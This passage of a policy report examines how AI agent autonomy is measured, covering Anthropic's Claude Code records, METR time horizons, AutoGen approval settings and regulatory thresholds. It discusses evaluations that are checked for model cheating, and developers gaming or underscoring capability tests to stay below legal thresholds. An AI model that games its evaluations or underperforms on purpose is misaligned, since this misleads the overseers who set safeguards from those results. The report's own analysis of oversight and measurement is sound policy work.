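Anthropic's February 2026 study used two kinds of records. The Claude Code records cover whole sessions, so Anthropic could see when users approved actions or stepped in. The other records are a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single requests by a model to use a tool) from agents that other companies had built on Claude. The tool calls cover many more kinds of work, but Anthropic couldn't link them into sessions.

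Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat from mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work.

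The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed along with better models. However, running time is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner even if users give it just as much freedom.

Anthropic also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the 99.9th percentile, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. This is weak evidence, as Anthropic partly recognises, because METR's figure measures how long tasks take humans. A model might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes, in which case the figures would show no gap.

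Records from Anthropic's own staff offer better support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, even as the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models also improved during those months, so the figures don't show that the earlier models could have managed with less help.

### Approving less and interrupting more

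Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached about 750. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, against 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action in advance and have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, counting approvals alone would exaggerate how much oversight people give up. The records fit this explanation but don't prove it. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Some of the change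 may simply come from users switching off the default approvals.

The agent limits its own autonomy too. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct a mistake. Inspecting the code would miss most of this, because the model can ask a question even when no setting requires it.

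### Agents built by other companies

Anthropic had Claude judge the tool calls from other companies' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Human involvement appeared in 67% of calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. Anthropic checked a sample and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for human involvement are probably lower.

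Claude also rated each call's autonomy from 1 to 10. Restaurant bookings scored around 3 or 4, while automated cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7. Anthropic did not strictly define each level for Claude, and it treats the scores as comparisons rather than precise measurements. It averages them across groups of similar actions, although the scale is only ordinal.

These records can make an agent look more independent than it is, because a company may have staff check the agent's work after it leaves Anthropic's system. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real. Agents that make many small tool calls count for more in the sample than agents that make a few, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. People may be slower to hand over control in law or medicine, where checking an answer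 takes more effort than running code to see whether it works.

All the data come from one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the conversations, so they relied on Claude's classifications. Other researchers can repeat the AutoGen pilot with public code, but they would need Anthropic's cooperation to check its usage figures.

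## Using the measures in law and company safety rules

### What rules ask for now

The EU AI Act refers to autonomy but does not measure it. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that operates "with varying levels of autonomy". An explanatory passage that Cihon and colleagues quote adds that such systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and this oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. These passages mainly concern granted autonomy.

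Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the European Commission considers when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, including evaluations of the model's capabilities and its level of autonomy. A time horizon could serve as evidence here, but the annex gives no figure for autonomy. The Act does presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, uses a training threshold of 10²⁶.

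Official reports already use capability trends as evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, estimates in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that performance in some areas doubles every eight months. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, METR's chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

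Companies tend to define safety thresholds by what a model could do. Google has critical capability levels for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came closer to a time horizon in 2024, with a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. None of these laws and policies sets a threshold in METR's time horizons or scores an agent's code.

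### What measurement could add

Companies' own figures are hard to compare. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes two. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. OpenAI estimates how often agents finish their tasks without human intervention. These figures measure different things, so a regulator can't use them to tell which company has automated more of its research. METR's results are comparable because it gives models from different companies the same tasks.

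A doubling time also lets lawmakers set duties in advance. Suppose a law required extra security for any model with a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months from the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026, models would reach that threshold in about nine months. At the older doubling time of seven months, they would take about 18 months.

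A law that sets a threshold for task length should state it in hours, because a "week" can mean 168 clock hours or about 40 working hours, a difference of about two doublings. Using the seven-month doubling time, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* projected week-long tasks in 2028 and month-long tasks in 2029. Those dates fit a 168-hour week.

Cihon and colleagues also suggest using code scores to set security requirements before anyone runs an agent. An agent that can run any code on the host machine needs stricter protection than one that can only search for restaurants. Scores from many applications would show which default settings developers keep, so the makers of software like AutoGen could choose safer defaults.

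Cihon and colleagues also want scores to clarify who is liable. If the code that Composio ran outside Docker had damaged someone's computer, the score would have helped show that Composio's developers, rather than Microsoft, had removed AutoGen's default protection.

### One model, with and without approvals

METR states that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. People often confuse the two. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote about tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", but those hours were OpenAI's estimate of how long the tasks would take a person. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

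Suppose a company builds two versions of an agent to pay its suppliers, using the original AutoGen and a model with a ten-hour time horizon. In the first, `human_input_mode` is `ALWAYS` and a clerk approves every payment. In the second, it is `NEVER` and the agent pays without asking. The model's time horizon is the same in both, but code inspection puts the first version in the lower band for human involvement and the second in the top band. The other four ratings are the same.

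A rule that makes developers protect powerful models from theft should treat both versions alike, because a thief could delete the approval step. A rule about human oversight should treat them differently, because the second version can send money to the wrong account before anyone notices. A threshold based on time horizons would miss some of the worst cases, such as a weak model with a ten-minute horizon that can make payments all day without approval.

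Capability still matters for oversight because it affects how well people can review what they approve. A clerk can check an invoice in a minute, but nobody can carefully review a day's worth of programming every hour. The Rundown AI reports that in October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents at once. People supervising that much work may approve actions without reading them. A regulator could therefore use time horizons to decide when a developer must supplement approvals with other checks, such as automatic monitoring.

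### Company data on real work

In November 2026, Naam compared METR-style horizons with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. For matching models at an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable model at the start of September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate, which implies that OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

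The METR figure in this comparison is Naam's extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. METR's own November figure of 27 hours was for 50% success. 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter, which would put this one at about 4.5 to 7 hours. That is 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so much of the 133-fold difference comes from the extrapolation.

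The companies' data also differ from METR's. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It updated the method in November. The first two rows below show the new success rates without human intervention, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows are rough calculations that apply METR's formula to those rates, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

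| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are especially uncertain because they lie far below the data's two-hour minimum. But the October figure is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio, and the small rise since March fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown slowly. The 50% horizon grew faster, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times as long as this 50% horizon, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the success rate.

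Some of the remaining gap may arise because METR times people who are new to the code. On METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, this difference in familiarity alone could explain a twelvefold gap.

Real requests also fail for reasons that METR's tasks mostly exclude. A researcher may change their mind and interrupt an agent, and the task no longer counts as unaided. Some requests may be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If one in ten were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, however short the tasks were.

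Other evidence suggests that part of the gap is real. METR (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, on issues from real software projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 changes that METR reviewed by hand was ready to use. Performance also varies widely by task within one company. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of end-to-end AI research, with people still involved.

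OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise since March may not come only from better models. Its data are still more relevant than METR's to someone deciding how closely to supervise an agent at OpenAI.

Vague thresholds make such comparisons harder. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, its agents completed 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks unaided. Both statements can be true, because the goal allows human direction and doesn't specify a success rate. A legal threshold would need to specify the success rate, the type of task, the help allowed and whose working time is used to measure task length.

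Overestimating an agent's time horizon does more harm under some rules than others. If a long time horizon triggers security duties, an overestimate makes those duties start too early, which costs money but doesn't make the public less safe. An overestimate does put people at risk when a rule lets a company remove human checks because the time horizon is long, so rules of this kind should rely on results from the specific job the agent will do.

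### Unmeasured models and private code

METR can't supply a time horizon for every model. Its May 2026 list had none for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, because test runs break down and people have to check for cheating. METR also publishes its estimates only after a model is public, which is too late for a rule that applies before release.

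These are limits of a small nonprofit, and a law could overcome some of them by requiring developers to pay for independent tests before release. METR already evaluates some unreleased models, but the developer's terms can restrict what outsiders learn. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose these removals, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

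Naam argues that Anthropic should publish as much as OpenAI does. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Such a law would work better if it specified the tracking method, because OpenAI changed its own between September and November.

Code inspection has a similar problem, because most commercial agents run on private code. A regulator could demand access, as tax inspectors do with company accounts, but it would also need people who understand each framework. Assigned levels avoid these difficulties because a developer can declare one for any product on the day of release, but outsiders then have to trust the developer's claim.

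### Gaming a threshold

A developer can raise a model's time horizon by training it on tasks like those in the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that descriptions of many of METR's tasks were public, and that only 14 of the tasks on METR's chart took people between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours. A company could write or buy training examples that resemble those tasks. The model would then score better without improving as much at other work.

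A legal threshold would instead tempt developers to score just below it to avoid legal duties. They could do this by giving the model poor tools or a small computing budget during the test. In a July review of ways to measure models, METR (2026) notes that a fixed budget is less informative when scores are still rising at high budgets. A rule would therefore have to set the budget or require testers to keep raising it until the score levels off.

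METR has some defences. It tries out different tools on a separate set of tasks, checks that the model had enough budget and keeps some tasks private. It also counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so nobody can create a 1,000-hour task by joining short ones together. A developer that tests its own models has less reason to be so careful, so a threshold would need an independent tester.

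Code scores are even easier to game. After an inspection, a developer can change one word, from `ALWAYS` to `NEVER`. Inspectors can check every new version, which takes little effort. They could also ask for usage records, which would show whether people were still approving actions.

Companies are having a similar argument about perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a possible measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards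 more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results.

Time horizons do better on the first point, because METR tests what a finished model can do, including anything it learned through reinforcement learning. For the same reason, a limit on time horizons would give companies less incentive to switch training methods. It might instead encourage them to improve models in areas that METR doesn't test. Kaplan's point about gaming applies to both measures, although developers would game them in different ways.

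Rules that react to sudden acceleration can also raise false alarms, because a measure can speed up for several reasons. METR reported a recent acceleration in OpenAI's perplexity data. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes most of it to two years of ordinary research reaching OpenAI's models at once, after earlier trouble with scaling up training. If that is right, a rule designed to detect AI speeding up its own development would have been triggered by mistake.

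### Levels set by measurement

Levels have an advantage in law because each one implies particular controls, whereas a developer can't tell from a time horizon of ten hours which controls to build. But a regulator can use measurements to decide which level applies, just as drink-driving laws set a limit on a continuous measure, blood alcohol.

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates. An independent body could review a developer's evidence and certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The payment agent might receive a certificate for Level 4, where the user is an approver. The version that never asks for approval would break the terms, and an inspector could find this in the code. If the developer added a new tool or a stronger model, the agent would no longer match its certificate and would need another review. Frequent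 updates could make that expensive.

Time horizons are harder to turn into levels. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. On the task-length scale based on METR's evaluations, that range covers Levels 3 to 5. Evenly spaced boundaries also would not mark equal steps in difficulty, because the curve Nguyen and Fithian found is uneven.

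A regulator could deal with the uncertainty by basing security duties on the top of the confidence interval. Opus 4.6 would then count as Level 5 until better tests narrowed the range. This rule would be strict on models that METR can't measure precisely, but it would give developers a reason to pay for longer tasks and more reliable measurements of how long humans take to do them.
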